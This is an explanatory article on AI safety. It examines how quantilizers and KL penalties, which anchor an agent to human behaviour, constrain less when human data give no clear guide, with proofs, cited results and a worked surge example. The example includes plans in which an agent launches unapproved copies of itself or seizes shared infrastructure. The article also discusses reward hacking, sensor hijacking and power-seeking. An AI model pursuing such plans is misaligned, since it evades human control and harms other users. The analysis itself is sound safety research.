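# Why quantilizers and KL penalties constrain less where human behavior gives no clear guide

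## Quantilizers, KL penalties and the human behavior they start from

A quantilizer and a KL-regularized policy are two designs for an artificial agent that pursues a goal without taking it to an extreme. Each starts from a *base distribution*, ρ (also called the prior, base policy or reference policy), which assigns a probability to every available action. Designers usually learn this distribution from human behavior. The agent then shifts probability toward actions that score well on its goal, and the design limits the shift. An agent that stays close to what people do should avoid most of the harm that people avoid, including harm that nobody thought to account for in the goal.

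That reasoning depends on human behavior being informative. There are many records of people answering emails and driving cars, but none of people copying themselves onto a second computer or rerouting network traffic by hand a thousand times a second, because no human can do either. For acts like these, ρ may be nearly uniform, arbitrary, or undefined, and it isn't clear how much of the constraint remains.

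### Why designers anchor an agent to people

Designers give an agent a score to raise, the *proxy utility* U. The score leaves out some of what they care about, and the harm from an action that U doesn't count is the action's *hidden cost*, c. *New paper*, a 2015 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives the typical example of an agent whose only task is to make money on the stock market. The agent may crash the market in the process because its utility function doesn't penalize a crash. The recorded cases are less serious. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists a program that played a boat-racing game by circling one spot to hit the same boost again and again, and never finished the race. Simulated walkers that researchers evolved for speed grew large legs and then fell over.

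Harder optimization makes the gap more dangerous, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that shows why. Suppose people care about several attributes of the world, and U rises with only some of them. When resources are limited, an optimizer can keep raising U by taking resources from the attributes that U omits. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

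Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In one of their models, training guarantees that the agent's values match human values except in some small share of the possible states of the world. If humans rate no state as perfect, a value function can meet this guarantee and still be catastrophic, even if it is wrong about only one state. Their example is a railroad junction with two trains and two switches, which gives four possible settings. Humans value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The agent agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1, so a maximizer with its values crashes the trains. The theorem shows that such a value function can meet the guarantee, not that training tends to produce one, and it concerns the limit of unlimited optimizing power.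 Cross and colleagues still take it as a reason to prefer designs that limit optimization, and they name quantilizers as one.

Human behavior helps because it carries information that U lacks. In a log of real dispatchers' choices, the crash setting would hardly ever appear, however highly the agent values it. Carey states the underlying assumption that a good teacher may leave something out of U but must then demonstrate it. Demonstrations are adequate to degree k if the hidden cost c, averaged over the actions people take, is at most k. Any guarantee that comes from anchoring an agent to human behavior depends on this assumption, and where people have never acted, there are no demonstrations for it to apply to.

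### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015. The agent ranks all actions by U and works down from the top until the actions it has passed hold a total probability of q under ρ. Then it picks one of them at random, in proportion to ρ:

Q(a) = ρ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and Q(a) = 0 if not.

(An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability.) With q = 0.1, the agent behaves like a person on their best day out of ten, as measured by U. At q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it settles on the action with the highest U among those to which ρ gives any probability. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under ρ, so if hidden costs are never negative, the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the human level.

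MIRI presents this as a precise version of *satisficing*, the policy of accepting anything good enough. A well-known problem with satisficing is that building a ruthless maximizer and letting it do the work also counts as good enough. Whether a quantilizer avoids this problem depends entirely on ρ assigning a very low probability to that kind of delegation, which few people, if any, have ever been in a position to carry out. MIRI warns in the announcement that a lot depends on how designers specify the base distribution.

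### KL penalties and KL budgets

KL regularization replaces the cut-off with a measure of distance. The KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) of the agent's policy π from ρ is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log( π(a)/ρ(a) ),

which is the average, over the actions the agent takes, of the log of how much more likely π makes them than ρ does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An agent that always picks an option to which ρ gives a probability of one half has moved log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The number grows large when π puts a lot of weight on something that ρ makes very rare, and this is why the measure appeals to people worried about safety.

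A *KL penalty* puts a price on distance. The agent maximizes

average U − λ · KL(π‖ρ),

where λ is the price of one nat, and the best policy is then ρ reweighted by an exponential in U. A *KL budget* sets a ceiling instead: the agent maximizes average U subject to KL(π‖ρ) ≤ B. The difference matters in practice. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, first tried a fixed penalty when they trained a language model to play a teacher. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward swamped the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to stop this, the agent never learned anything. They switched to budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a whole conversation.

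Natasha Jaques and colleagues had used KL control on sequence and dialogue models in 2017 and 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to a large pretrained language model, OpenAI's GPT-2. They asked people which of four texts was best, trained a reward model on the answers, and then trained GPT-2 to raise that reward minus a KL penalty. The penalty kept the outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was reliable. In the tasks where GPT-2 continued a story, the human judges rated only style, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and relevant. Ρ therefore supplied part of the goal that the reward left out, which is the reason for anchoring to it. The same λ led to quite different KL divergences from ρ in different runs, so for these tasks they adjusted λ during training to reach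 a target of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment.

This became standard practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned language models into chatbots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a KL distance to a reference model as the most popular form of regularization, present in most implementations as of 2026. The KL term is less common where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the term may be unnecessary in such cases and may hold training back. DAPO, a training method for reasoning models, drops it. According to *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), this creates a risk that the model drifts into incoherent output.

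Automatic checkers make mistakes too. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a KL divergence of K nats can change the probability of answers that are wrong but pass the check by at most √(K/2). The penalty limits how far the policy moves but has no bearing on whether it moves toward right or wrong answers. The final probability of a wrong answer is therefore sure to be small only if it was already small under the reference model. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and no longer constrains anything, since a probability can't change by more than 1, and Ziegler and colleagues used targets well above 2 nats. Sharper inequalities exist for larger distances, but they also depend on the reference model's probability of the bad outcome.

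### A surge and 1,000 plans

Suppose an agent has to keep an online service running through a surge in traffic, and it has 1,000 candidate plans. Most are things an engineer might do: add servers from the approved pool, drop low-priority requests, or postpone the overnight jobs. The other ten launch unapproved copies of the agent or seize infrastructure that the service shares with other users. U is the number of requests served, and these ten plans score highest. U doesn't measure the loss of human control or the damage to everyone else's systems.

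Suppose first that the surge is a familiar one, like the traffic of a holiday sale. Engineers have handled many of these, and ρ, learned from their responses, gives the ten dangerous plans a total probability of one in a million. Now suppose that the surge is like nothing on record and ρ is flat, so each plan gets one in a thousand and the ten together get one in a hundred. The plans are as harmful as before, but their total probability under ρ is ten thousand times higher, and it depends only on how many plans of each kind happen to be on the list.

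Two properties of ρ are useful in describing the change. *Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(a) log ρ(a).

Entropy is largest when all options are equally likely, and for 1,000 equally likely plans it is log 1,000, about 6.91 nats. But ρ can have high entropy and still guide the agent away from harmful plans. If the engineers in the familiar surge have no preference among the 990 ordinary plans, entropy is already about 6.90 nats. This is only a hundredth of a nat lower than when all 1,000 plans are equally likely, yet the 10 harmful plans are 10,000 times less likely. A *diffuse* prior, one that spreads its probability over many different actions and hardly ranks them, is a safety problem when it includes the harmful actions in that spread.

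The *support* of ρ is the set of actions with any probability at all:

supp(ρ) = {a : ρ(a) > 0}.

All 1,000 plans are in the support in both versions of the surge. If the ten had zero probability, a quantilizer could never pick them. Neither could an agent with a KL penalty, because a policy must also give them zero probability to keep the penalty finite, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Carey shows that if a strategy sometimes takes an action outside the support, there is no limit to how bad the result can be, because the demonstrations put no bound on the hidden harm of an action nobody demonstrated.

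### Four ways a prior can fail to guide

A flat ρ is a failure with two possible causes that look the same from outside. Engineers might really spread their choices across all 1,000 plans, including the ten dangerous ones. Or the model that predicts them might assign probability to those ten plans even though engineers would never choose them. Cohen and colleagues separate the *trusted policy*, which is how the people actually behave, from the base policy, which is a prediction of that behavior. In an unfamiliar situation, a well-calibrated predictor has to leave some probability on acts the people would never commit, because it has too little evidence to rule them out.

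A prior can also be undefined. Ziegler and colleagues write the probability of a response to a given text as the probability of the text followed by the response, divided by the probability of the text. If we replace the text with a situation and the response with an action, this ratio is zero over zero when the situation has never occurred and ρ assigns probability only to what has occurred. No amount of human data can settle its value, so it will depend on either a convention the designer chooses or how the learning algorithm generalizes.

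Or ρ may give an action zero probability, which rules it out. Ruling out the ten dangerous plans would be welcome. But if ρ gives zero probability to anything people have never done, it also rules out harmless plans that need machine speed. In a new enough situation, it might rule out every plan that would work.

The remaining failure is a model that is confident without evidence. In a familiar surge, a very good model of one particular engineer might put nearly all its probability on a single plan. That leaves a quantilizer little to choose from, but the evidence justifies the model's confidence. In an unprecedented surge, a model might also put 99% on a single plan, because the surge superficially resembles its training data. The agent is then safe only if that plan happens to be harmless. If it is one of the ten, staying close to ρ means carrying it out.

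The question of plain optimization arises when the prior is nearly uniform or undefined. Zeros and false confidence also matter because a learned model can slide from one condition into another. The output layer of an ordinary language model gives every possible next token a positive probability, so its probabilities are never undefined or exactly zero. Even in a situation with no human precedent, the model outputs a full set of probabilities, which may be spread out or sharply peaked. An act the trusted humans would never perform gets a small positive probability instead of zero.

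Plain optimization means choosing whatever scores highest on U, regardless of ρ. Every anchored agent approaches this as q or λ shrinks toward zero, because even an excellent prior then stops constraining the choice among actions in its support. It is harder to say what happens when q, λ or the budget stays fixed and only ρ goes flat. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, gives one reason for concern. If the reference model makes two outputs equally likely, their relative probability under a KL penalty depends only on the proxy reward. The same holds for every pair among 1,000 equally likely plans, so U alone determines their ranking and the ten dangerous plans come first. But a flat ρ doesn't remove the limits on concentration. A quantilizer must still draw at random from a fraction q of the distribution, and a KL-regularized agent is still penalized for every nat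 of divergence from ρ, so neither can put all its probability on the top plan unless its settings are loose enough.

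## The quantilizer's guarantee under a flat base distribution

The protection a quantilizer's 1/q limit gives depends on how much harm the base distribution ρ already contains. The short proof of the limit shows where human behavior enters the argument.

### Deriving the bound

Start with a single action. By definition Q(a) is ρ(a)/q inside the top fraction and zero below it, so only an action that straddles the cut-off needs checking. Its leftover probability is at most ρ(a)/q, because the actions from the top down to this one hold at least q of the total probability. So for every action,

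Q(a) ≤ ρ(a)/q.

Now multiply both sides by the hidden cost c(a) and add up over all actions. As long as c is never negative, this gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ρ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost under ρ. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 10 times that of its base distribution, as MIRI puts it, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. If the demonstrations are adequate to degree k, the sum on the right is at most k, so the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most k/q.

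Neither step uses the fact that ρ came from people, so the inequality would hold even if the designers had chosen ρ at random. Human behavior matters only for k. When people do a job competently and avoid the harms that U leaves out, the designers have a reason to think that k is small.

The condition that c is never negative also matters, because people's actions can have hidden benefits. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 1 and the other half a hidden cost of 1. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look perfectly adequate. But if the harmful half also scores higher on U, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half and does a full unit of harm. Carey extends the guarantee to cover this. If no action has a hidden benefit above b, the expected hidden cost is at most

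k/q + b(1 − q)/q,

which in this example comes to exactly 1. With q = 0.01 the second term grows to 99b, so even modest hidden benefits make the guarantee weak. If there is no ceiling on hidden benefits and no limit on hidden harms either, Carey shows that only exact imitation of the demonstrators has any guarantee at all.

### Why no other policy can promise more

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a particular sense, and Carey restates the result for k-adequate demonstrations. Assume again that hidden costs are never negative. Take any policy S that stays within the support of ρ, and find the action a* whose probability S has raised by the largest factor. Call that factor 1/q. Now imagine an adversary who chooses the hidden costs, subject only to the rule that they average k under ρ. The adversary puts everything on a*, giving it a cost of k/ρ(a*). Under ρ the average is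 k, as the rule requires. Under S it is

S(a*) · k/ρ(a*) = k/q,

the same as the worst case for a q-quantilizer. So S is no safer than the quantilizer in its worst case. It also can't have a higher average U, because the quantilizer already gives the best actions all the probability that a factor of 1/q permits. No policy can therefore guarantee a better total of U minus hidden cost than the best-chosen quantilizer.

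This is a strong result, but it takes ρ and k as given. It shows designers how to use a base distribution they have reason to trust, but doesn't help them decide whether to trust one.

### Three games with plenty of demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which people had supplied examples of play. In each, the agent received a proxy score that differed from the real objective:

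| Game | Proxy score | Real objective | Human trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

The ordinary reinforcement learners exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers, which learned to copy the highest-scoring human runs, did better on the real objective every time.

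They did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. This is awkward because Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the theory provides a guarantee, since there the hidden part of the objective can only subtract points. (Carey is also inconsistent about the settings: the methods section gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, which excludes 0.01.)

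This may be partly because a real quantilizer has only a sample from ρ and only approximates Q, and both add error that the theorem doesn't include. The games are also a favorable case for anchoring because they have hundreds or thousands of human runs to learn from. In all of them, the agent faces only situations that some player had already faced.

### The 1,000 plans again

In the online service example, the ten dangerous plans score highest on U, so a quantilizer includes them before any others. If ρ gives them a total probability of h, the quantilizer picks one of them with probability h/q, or with certainty if q is h or less. The value of h is one in a million in the familiar surge and one in a hundred under the flat prior.

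| q | Chance of a dangerous plan, familiar surge | Chance of a dangerous plan, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

If each dangerous plan does one unit of hidden harm, these figures are also the expected hidden harm, and at every setting they equal the bound k/q or the maximum possible harm, whichever is smaller. So the theorem still holds under the flat prior. At q = 0.01 it limits expected harm to one unit, which is how much the agent does.

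With a flat prior, the top 1% is the ten plans with the highest U, and all ten are dangerous. The agent with q = 0.01 picks one of these at random, each with a one-in-ten chance, but U alone determines which plans are candidates. At q = 0.001 there is only one candidate, so the quantilizer becomes a plain optimizer. In the familiar surge, q would have to fall to one in a million before all the candidates were dangerous.

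Designers can't fix this by choosing a larger, more cautious q. To lower the flat-prior risk to 0.0001, the limit for the familiar surge at q = 0.01, they would need q = 100, but q can't exceed 1. At q = 1 the agent picks from all 1,000 plans at random, which is a poor way to run an online service, and it still picks a dangerous plan 1% of the time.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in designing agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the acceptable level of risk as a knob. Turning it up seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. In the table, a designer who tries q = 0.1 under the flat prior will see no harm nine times out of ten. Lowering q to 0.01 then raises U further and makes the harm certain.

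Suppose the designers don't know h, and know only that no plan can do more than L units of harm. Then k might be as large as L, and the worst-case hidden cost is L at every setting of q, including q = 1. The setting with the best guarantee is therefore the one with the highest U, which is plain optimization. Carey proves a related result, that when hidden harm has a limit and hidden benefit has none, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or pure imitation, and never from a quantilizer in between. Few designers would maximize because of this argument, but it shows that the guarantee gives them no reason to optimize less when they know nothing about k.

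### A guarantee that needs no human data

Designers usually know something, though, and they might reasonably believe that most ways of getting a high score are honest, even when no human has tried any of them. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a theorem based on this belief. The theorem is the best reply to the worry about flat priors.

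Their agent moves among a finite number of states, N. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward, and the agent sees only the observed one. In a *corrupt* state the two differ. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The agent first wanders at random until it has visited every state. Then it picks a state uniformly at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, goes there and stays. The agent uses no human demonstrations, so it is in effect a quantilizer with a flat prior over states.

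The theorem assumes that at most m states are corrupt. (The paper calls this number q, but it is a count of states and has nothing to do with the fraction q of a quantilizer.) It also assumes an easy environment, in which

- the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps;
- the agent can stay in any state it likes;
- high rewards are common, in the sense that for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a reward below δ.

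The last condition means, for example, that at least half of the states are worth 0.5 or more. It leaves at least (1 − δ)N states above the threshold, of which at most m are corrupt. In the worst case a corrupt state is worth nothing and every other state above the threshold is worth exactly δ, so the average true reward is at least

δ · (1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N). With it, the agent's long-run regret, meaning how far its average true reward falls short of what a fully informed agent would get, is at most

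1 − (1 − √(m/N))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this bound is about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have regret close to 1, the worst possible. So can a more careful agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward.

The theorem applies to the 1,000 plans if each plan is treated as a state. Ten corrupt plans make m/N equal to 0.01, so the threshold is 0.9 and the regret is at most 0.19. The agent draws from at least 100 plans, of which at most ten are dangerous, so the chance of a dangerous plan is at most one in ten, as in the flat-prior case with q = 0.1 in the table above. Everitt and colleagues count this as a good result because a corrupt state is worth zero, so the agent loses only a tenth of its reward. But a one-in-ten chance is terrible if a dangerous plan means losing control of the agent. A reward scale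 with a floor at zero can't represent that difference, whereas the bound k/q holds however bad a single action is.

The exploration phase is also a problem. The agent tries every state before choosing, and the regret formula ignores any losses during this phase because it averages over an unlimited future. Exploration does no lasting damage in a world without traps, but an agent that had to try all 1,000 plans would launch unapproved copies of itself, which may be irreversible.

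The theorem still disproves the claim that a quantilizer with a flat prior is always as bad as a maximizer. But with a flat prior, safety comes from harmful options being rare among the high-scoring ones, whereas with an informative prior it comes from humans avoiding harmful actions.

### When harmful options are rare

In some tasks, strategies that exploit the reward are plausibly rare. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat race in which a program circled one spot to collect points. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent willing to give up 20% of its score could draw from a large range of winning strategies. They also consider an agent that hijacks its own reward signal. Hijacking yields much more reward than doing the task as intended, but it may take a very deliberate sequence of actions, and few sequences would achieve it.

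A goal that can be fully met also helps. Suppose U stops rising once the service handles every request, and 190 ordinary plans achieve this along with the ten dangerous ones. Then 200 plans tie for first place, and an agent that splits ties evenly will pick a dangerous one 5% of the time, whether q is 0.1 or 0.01.

Hard tasks suit a quantilizer less well, because ordinary methods may all fail. Everitt and colleagues illustrated this with a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Depending on the version, one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the rest were worth little. With δ = 0.8, the value that the formula recommends, the average true reward after a million steps was 0.765 with four goal tiles, 0.504 with two, and 0.049 with one. In the one-goal version, choosing evenly between the goal tile and the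 corrupt tile would have averaged about 0.45, much more than the agent got. A looser threshold of 0.2 raised the one-goal average to 0.378. A standard learner that maximized observed reward got less than 0.04 in every version. Most of the grid's tiles are worth 0.1, which violates the assumption that high rewards are common. Real tasks often violate it in the same way.

Rarity also depends on what one counts. A single corrupt state may have thousands of routes leading in and out, and then most of the high-scoring policies could be different ways of collecting the same false reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that drawing at random from the best policies would not help in such a case. Their general version of the agent therefore groups policies by the states that supply their reward. This drops the assumption that the agent can stay where it likes, but the guarantee becomes weak, because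 an agent that spends most of its time traveling collects little reward from any one state. They describe this version as unsuitable for practical use. (How designers list the options matters for every flat prior, even when no rewards are corrupt.)

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that dangerous outcomes are always rare. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) study choices where one set of outcomes is larger than another. For example, a simplified game of Pac-Man might end in three ways: a ghost catches the player, the player reaches a cherry, or the player reaches an apple. Two of the three require staying alive. Any utility function over these outcomes has several versions, made by reassigning its utilities among the outcomes in every possible way. For a quantilizer with a uniform prior over outcomes, the versions that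 make survival more likely than death outnumber those that do the opposite by at least two to one. In general, if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller, the ratio is at least n to one.

Staying alive keeps options open in Pac-Man, where it is harmless. But acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown also keep options open, and if most reachable outcomes require such steps, a uniform prior over outcomes favors taking them. In the surge, an agent that has seized the shared infrastructure can probably bring about many end states that an agent restricted to the approved servers can't. Ten dangerous plans out of 1,000 might then lead to most of the possible outcomes, and a uniform prior over outcomes would give those ten plans most of the probability.

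The result gives every rearrangement of the utilities equal weight, but designers choose U for a purpose, and a U that rewards ordinary service might well favor the smaller set. Turner and Tadepalli also prove it for a uniform prior, so it doesn't carry over to a ρ in which people have made power-seeking rare. The result still undercuts the assumption that harmful options must be a small minority just because they seem exotic to us.

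It is also hard to check whether harmful plans are a minority of the high-scoring ones. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how anyone would estimate the expected error of a trusted distribution. For a familiar surge, the incident record gives a rough estimate, because it shows how much damage engineers did when they handled similar surges, including kinds of damage that nobody had thought to put into U. An unprecedented surge has no such record, so someone has to examine the high-scoring plans and judge how many are harmful, and that person can only count the harms they recognize.

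## The KL penalty under a flat base distribution

Unlike a quantilizer, a KL penalty doesn't limit how much more likely any single action can become. It penalizes the agent for moving away from ρ, so the agent will move away whenever the gain in U exceeds the penalty. With a flat ρ, the agent is still penalized for concentrating on a few actions, but the penalty no longer depends on which actions they are.

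### The best policy under a penalty

The agent maximizes average U − λ · KL(π‖ρ), and its best policy is

π\*(a) = ρ(a) · exp(U(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(a) · exp(U(a)/λ) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logs of the formula and solving for U gives

U(a) = λ · log( π\*(a)/ρ(a) ) + λ · log Z.

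Now put this into the objective for any policy π. The terms in ρ cancel, which leaves

average U − λ · KL(π‖ρ) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π\*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* beats every other policy.

The formula is easiest to interpret for a pair of actions:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = ( ρ(a)/ρ(b) ) · exp( (U(a) − U(b))/λ ).

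Each extra λ of utility multiplies the odds of a over b by e, about 2.72. Human behavior affects these odds only through the ratio ρ(a)/ρ(b), which is always 1 under a flat base distribution.

Under a KL penalty, two actions with the same U and the same prior probability stay equally likely. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, count this as an advantage of KL-regularized training, because it keeps a language model from abandoning one correct solution in favor of another. It is less desirable when one of the two actions does hidden harm. Suppose again that 190 ordinary plans and the ten dangerous ones all handle the whole surge equally well, so these 200 have U = 1 and the rest have U = 0. With λ = 0.1, the dangerous plans get about 5% of the probability under the flat prior and 0.0005% under the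 familiar one. U is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from ρ.

### A reward for randomness

When ρ is uniform over N actions, every ρ(a) is 1/N, and the divergence becomes

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log( N · π(a) ) = log N − H(π).

The agent therefore maximizes

average U + λ · H(π) − λ · log N.

The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect the choice of policy. The remaining term is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for acting randomly. The result is the objective of *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also derives as KL control with a uniform prior.

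*Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) lists several reasons researchers want that bonus: better exploration, learning several solutions to a task, and robustness to disturbances and modeling errors. None of these depends on knowing which actions are harmful. The same paper questions whether a uniform policy is a sensible reference policy when there are very many possible actions, and tests more sophisticated ones.

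Under a flat prior over 1,000 plans, committing to any single plan gives a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, whether the plan adds servers from the approved pool or launches unapproved copies of the agent. Under the familiar prior, committing to an ordinary plan still gives 6.9 nats, but committing to a dangerous one gives 16.1. That 9.2-nat difference is all the protection the engineers' record provides, and it disappears when ρ is flat.

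The total penalty is also limited. Entropy can't be negative, so the penalty never exceeds λ · log N, which is 0.69 units of U at λ = 0.1. If any plan scores more than 0.69 above the average plan, the agent does better by committing to it than by picking at random, no matter how much hidden harm the plan does. An informative prior sets no fixed maximum, because the penalty for committing to an action grows without limit as the action's probability under ρ approaches zero.

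A flat anchor still makes the agent less sensitive to small mistakes in U. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) uses a uniform prior to make separately trained agents behave alike. One of its theorems implies that if two utility functions never differ by more than d, the resulting policies are within 2d/λ nats of each other. So if U is wrong by at most 0.01 on every plan, then at λ = 0.1 the agent is within 0.2 nats of the policy it would have with the correct U. But if U leaves out a full unit of harm, the bound at the same λ is 20 nats, far too loose to help. A flat anchor therefore doesn't protect against large omissions, which were the reason for anchoring the agent to people.

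### The 1,000 plans with a penalty

Return to the simplest version of the surge, in which the ten dangerous plans have U = 1 and the other 990 have U = 0. If the ten have a total probability of h under ρ, the optimal policy gives them

h · e^(1/λ) / (1 − h + h · e^(1/λ)).

As before, h is one in a million in the familiar surge and one in a hundred under the flat prior.

| λ | Dangerous plans, familiar surge | Dangerous plans, flat prior |
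|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | more than 99.99% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent nearly always behaves acceptably in the familiar surge but nearly always picks a dangerous plan in the new one, even though U and the designers' settings are the same in both.

The bottom row shows that the penalty can fail even with an informative prior. In the familiar surge, cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the agent's probability of choosing a dangerous plan from 2.2% to 99.8%, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of ρ. Making dangerous plans 10,000 times rarer adds only about 9.2 to the value of 1/λ at which they become more likely than not, while halving λ from 0.1 adds 10 to 1/λ.

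### The same plans with a budget

An agent with a KL budget needs −log h nats to move all of its probability onto the ten plans, which is 4.6 nats under the flat prior and 13.8 under the familiar one. Under the flat prior, a budget of 6.9 nats or more has no effect, because even committing to a single plan takes only 6.9 nats.

It would be natural to expect a 4.6-nat budget to keep the agent safe in the familiar surge, where the full move costs three times as much. But the agent doesn't have to move all the way. Dymetman's formula for the cost of giving the ten plans a total probability of μ is

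μ · log(μ/h) + (1 − μ) · log( (1 − μ)/(1 − h) ).

With h at one in a million, this reaches 4.6 nats when μ is about 38%. The KL divergence is an average over what the agent does, so the log ratio can be large some of the time if it is small otherwise. Here it is about 12.9 nats on the 38% of occasions when the agent picks a dangerous plan and about −0.5 on the other 62%, which gives an average of 4.6.

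A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also has a KL divergence from ρ of log 100, or 4.6 nats, but it picks a dangerous plan only 0.01% of the time in the familiar surge, because it can't make any plan more than 100 times as likely as it is under ρ. To hold a budgeted agent to 0.01%, the designers would have to set B at about 0.0004 nats, which would leave it almost no room to improve on ordinary behavior. Under the flat prior this difference disappears, and at 4.6 nats both designs put all their probability on the dangerous plans.

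### When the result approaches plain optimization

A flat prior removes the limit on the direction in which the agent optimizes but not the limit on how much it optimizes. At λ = 1 the agent is still mostly random, and it picks a dangerous plan 2.7% of the time rather than always. Whether that remaining limit matters depends on the gap in U between the best actions and the others. Suppose k actions tie for the highest U, and every other action scores at least Δ less. Under a flat prior, the probability that the agent picks something other than the best is at most

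( (N − k)/k ) · exp(−Δ/λ).

So the agent is close to a plain optimizer when λ is well below Δ / log(N/k). In the surge, Δ is 1 and N/k is 100, so the threshold is about 0.22. At λ = 0.11, the ten plans have 99% of the probability.

The dangerous plans get much less probability when the gap in utility is smaller. Suppose the ordinary plans have utilities spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. At λ = 0.1, the dangerous plans then get about 20% of the probability under the flat prior instead of 99.6%, because many ordinary plans score nearly as well. Cutting λ to 0.02 raises their share to 98.5%. The size of the list matters less, since only its logarithm affects the result. Hussing and colleagues similarly prove that, in tasks with many steps, the lasting error in the agent's value estimates is at most proportional to λ · log N.

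Only the ratio U/λ matters, so making U ten times larger has the same effect as making λ ten times smaller. This can weaken the penalty in an unprecedented situation. If U counts requests served, and a new surge brings ten times as many requests as any before it, the gaps in U may also be ten times as wide. Under the flat prior, a λ of 1, chosen to be cautious, would then give the dangerous plans 99.6% of the probability, as λ = 0.1 did before.

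Turner and Tadepalli's argument about power-seeking also applies here. Their main condition is that reassigning utilities among outcomes can redirect the agent's choice. A KL-regularized agent with a flat base distribution ρ over outcomes meets this condition, because swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps their probabilities. An informative ρ breaks this symmetry, because outcomes people avoid stay unlikely unless U strongly favors them.

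These figures all assume that training reaches the optimal policy, which it may not. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested an agent with 100 actions in four equal blocks, two of which earn a reward. With every positive KL penalty they tried, ordinary reinforcement learning kept both rewarded blocks in use. Training went worse in Dymetman's example, where the agent writes sequences of three symbols and earns a reward if the first matches the last. The base model is only mildly uneven across the 27 possible sequences, nine of which earn the reward. But the agent's model can take account only of the previous symbol, so it can't represent the optimal policy. At λ = 0.1, that policy would give about half of its probability to the six rewarded sequences whose symbols aren't all the same. The trained agent instead put 97% on a single sequence. So even the limit on concentration can fail if λ is small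 and the agent's model is too simple to spread its choices correctly.

### Why one λ can't suit every situation

Designers could try choosing λ for the worst case. Keeping the dangerous plans at 2% requires λ = 0.10 in the familiar surge and λ = 1.42 under the flat prior. At λ = 1.42, a full unit of extra utility only doubles the odds of a plan, so in familiar surges the agent would hardly improve on an average engineer.

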